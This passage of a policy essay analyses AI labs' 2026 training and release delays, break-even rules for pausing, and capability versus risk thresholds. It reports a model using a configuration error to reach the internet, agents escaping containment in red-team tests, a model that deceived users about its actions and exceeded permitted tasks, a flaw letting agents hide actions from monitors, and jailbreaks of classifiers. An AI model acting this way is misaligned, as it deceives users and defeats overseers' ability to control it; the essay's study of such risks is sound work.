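OpenAI also slowed the training of later models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs produced more evidence about alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

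This delay had option value because OpenAI could find a problem in the smaller runs before committing to the large one. But OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, also said that staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

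In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had tried to escape from the new system and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found. Having agents try to escape is a better test than reviewing the written plans, because a successful escape would have been clear evidence against resuming.

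### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it on 28 September, after internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

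These faults were partly a side effect of an improvement. The new model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* says OpenAI finds it difficult to make an agent persistent while keeping it within its permissions. The company planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

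The published evidence compares the model with its predecessor. That comparison is easy to make, but by itself it is a poor rule for releases. In the worked case, delay is better when the probability of harm is above 2%. Suppose a developer refuses to release any model worse than its last one. If the old model had a 1% probability of harm and the new one 1.5%, the developer would delay, although releasing had the lower expected loss. If the old model had a 5% probability and the new one 4%, the rule would allow a release, although delay was better.

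Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, thought OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout was so obviously right that it was "peculiar" to debate it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. All brakes fail sometimes, though, so a carmaker has to know how often, and Baronchelli added that the published information does not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

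By November, OpenAI had made the process more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. The company now also uses safety cases, so anyone who wants to move a model forward has to produce evidence. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The post does not specify how much risk a model may carry into the next stage.

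### Anthropic's three delays

Amodei announced Anthropic's delays on 30 November. The six-week delay applies to the start of training for a new model, while the hold on releases applies to finished models and has no fixed length. Some reports confused the two, including *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), which describes a six-week delay to a model's public release.

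Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety work, on top of dozens already moved, and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These steps are evidence that Anthropic was using the time, but weaker evidence about r, because the number of flaws fixed does not show how many remain or how much harder the weights are to steal.

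Anthropic held back releases because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models. The remedy is to improve the classifiers, and testers can measure progress by trying to get forbidden help past them. But better classifiers do little about a model that misbehaves without being asked to. Anthropic separately limited its employees' use of one new model while it strengthened monitoring.

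Some launches went ahead despite the hold. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released updated versions of its leading models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November.

The 14-day wait applies to each newly trained model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. The rule is intended to slow recursive self-improvement, in which models help build better successors. Since METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, 14 days leaves time for roughly one evaluation, but no finding would automatically extend the wait. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment. The rule would be more useful if the company also said which test results would keep a model out of research.

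### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had called for a slower pace in September for two reasons. AI was advancing much faster because models were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

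He also explained why he did not support a pause in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the faults researchers need to understand, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the break-even rule, he thinks r was close to zero in 2023 and is now large.

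Amodei (2026) makes this view more general in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they test their safeguards, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, and says the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

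This is a good reason to ask for conditional forecasts, but forecasts are still necessary. When the safety work ends and the developer must decide, some probability remains, and the developer can't choose it.

The argument also supports a delay only if it is long enough to change the risk. If 18 months of safety work would halve the risk at a steady rate, six weeks would remove only about 5% of it. At the worked case's costs, a six-week delay would cost about $46 million and break even at a 9% probability of harm, well above the developer's forecast of 2.8%. If the harm would cost $200 billion, in line with Amodei's fear about the internet, the break-even probability would be about 0.4%. Six weeks may also remove more than 5% of the risk if Anthropic uses them to fix an urgent weakness, such as poor protection of the weights.

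Even if Anthropic could make its own models very safe, its delay would not remove the risk from a careless rival. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which responsible practices help a company attract staff and customers, so competitors copy them. If this works, the delay has a larger r than its direct effect suggests. As evidence, he says that in his experience rivals take more interest in a practice after hearing from job candidates that they chose Anthropic because of it.

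The blogger thezvi objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that developers can build AI safely. Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic comes to believe otherwise, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find out. The promise's value depends on the tests behind it, and Amodei's essay names no result that would make Anthropic stop.

### Can outsiders verify a delay?

The blog Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original plan to start training in November or will see when training starts. It does accept that the schedule changed. In October, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors in a document that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Outsiders therefore have fair evidence that the delay is real, but almost none about how much safety progress Anthropic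 will consider enough in January.

As a remedy, Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, with about as much access as employees have. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture are doing this work at Anthropic. But thezvi says that AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

In a review at OpenAI, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the fixes by the time they reported, three weeks after training resumed.

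### Are the delays too short?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the plans a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Its computer model estimates how much later two milestones would arrive if companies waited before using new models in research, assuming they kept doing so throughout the period of rapid progress:

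| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as at Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. In the same model, the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks two or three days is a slight underestimate.

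The small figure is a weaker criticism of the training delay than it seems. Anthropic delayed mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment before training, and six more weeks of that work may be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. But the estimate counts against Amodei's description of the delay as "very substantial", because Anthropic may give up little of its lead if research hardly slows down.

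Anthropic's share price is poor evidence of what the delay cost. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports, which may suggest that investors did not regard the delay as costly, but index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close.

Lifland's larger disagreement is about r. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. On his view, a delay of weeks has a low r even when a company uses it well.

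### Do the delays help rivals?

Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead and a quarter of a six-month one. Meanwhile, Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* drew the same contrast between OpenAI, which was slowing down, and Meta, which was speeding up.

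As in the race models, a rival's progress weakens the case for delay only if the rival would cause the same harm. Better protection of the weights may even slow rivals, since a developer that steals a finished model gains far more than six weeks.

Some critics have the opposite worry, that rules on pacing would protect the leading companies. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that only companies with large legal departments could cope with such rules, and that those companies would end up writing them. He also asks who would control officials with the power to shut a model down. These objections apply to the legislation that Amodei wants and are not reasons for Anthropic to train its next model sooner.

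### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

OpenAI's "critical" level is a capability threshold, defined by what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares this approach with risk thresholds, which directly set how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the probability of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points.

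They consider risk thresholds more principled, because capability matters only through the harm it may cause. Astra's hacking ability, for example, did not fall between August and September, but the risk from releasing it presumably did, as OpenAI improved the safeguards. A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when it needs better safeguards, but it must also judge the remaining risk to decide when they are good enough.

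However, nobody can estimate these risks reliably. A risk threshold also encourages low estimates, because a team that wants to release its model only needs a figure below the limit. In the worked case, the developer could meet a 2% limit by lowering its estimate of the chance that the model is severe from 20% to 13%, and few outsiders could show that the lower estimate was dishonest.

Developers can also cheat on capability thresholds, by testing a model half-heartedly or by changing the threshold. But outsiders with access to the model can repeat a test, and earlier versions of a policy are hard to hide. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including warning signs for it, before training a model at the third level. It released a model under third-level protections in May 2025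 without publishing those warning signs. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and it had published the changes. Journalists could find the discrepancy because the promise was about a document rather than a private estimate.

Koessler and her colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. They say companies should first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the acceptable level of risk. As risk estimates improve, risk thresholds could play a more direct part in decisions.

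A fixed risk threshold still differs from a break-even probability, which changes with the cost of waiting. If a delay in the worked case cost $10 million instead of $100 million, the break-even probability, p*, would fall from 2% to 0.2%. A developer with a fixed limit of 2% would release a model with a 1% probability of harm, even though the $10 million delay would prevent $50 million of expected harm. A risk threshold works better as a ceiling, like the one Howard wanted on imposed risks, with developers applying the break-even rule to risks below it.

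### Company frameworks and the law

Anthropic's 2024 policy required it to upgrade its safeguards when a model reached certain capability thresholds, and the company had pledged to pause if it could not. It changed the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on risk reports and published plans for safety work.

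The break-even rule somewhat supports the change, since r might be low for a pause by Anthropic alone if an equally dangerous rival was close behind. But a company can nearly always say that its lead is not significant, especially when its chief executive puts the usual gap at a few months. Read strictly, the policy may seldom require a pause, and it may not have required Anthropic's November delays.

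Legal requirements mostly concern process. Companies can use the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define risk levels in advance, mainly by capability. They must also allow a safety margin and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but lets them choose their own thresholds.

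| Framework or law | Condition for going ahead | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | No firm bar if the company lacks a significant lead | Anthropic |
| EU code of practice | The company judges the risk acceptable | The company, supervised by the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | The company follows its published framework | The company, with fines for violations |
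| Amodei's proposed US law | The risk to the public is not "unacceptable" | A government agency, after outside tests |

None of these standards sets a numerical probability of harm. The EU code comes closest to a conventional risk threshold because signatories may use risk estimates to define their levels, but each company still decides what is acceptable. Signatories must define the levels beforehand, which makes them harder to change when a launch is near.

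Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that laws requiring only transparency are no longer sufficient because AI is advancing so quickly. Amodei's proposed law would require outside tests and let the government block a model's release or even its internal use. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had obeyed the new rules. This would narrow the gap between private and social thresholds.

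thezvi worries that companies could meet requirements for risk reports without taking them seriously. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. Lifland supports the power to block releases but expects disputed judgements, since nobody yet has a good way to measure the risks. He still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

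The US government had already tried something similar in June, when it suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. It said one of them, Fable, could return once Anthropic fixed a jailbreak. Thezvi's *AI #173* argues that no such fix was possible, because a model that can write secure code can also find flaws in code, and the classifiers could not separate the two. Anthropic could comply only by making Fable much worse at programming or by giving up on blocking such requests. OpenAI dealt with the same problem in September by restricting who could use Astra's most advanced skills, which a company can do without first solving jailbreaks.
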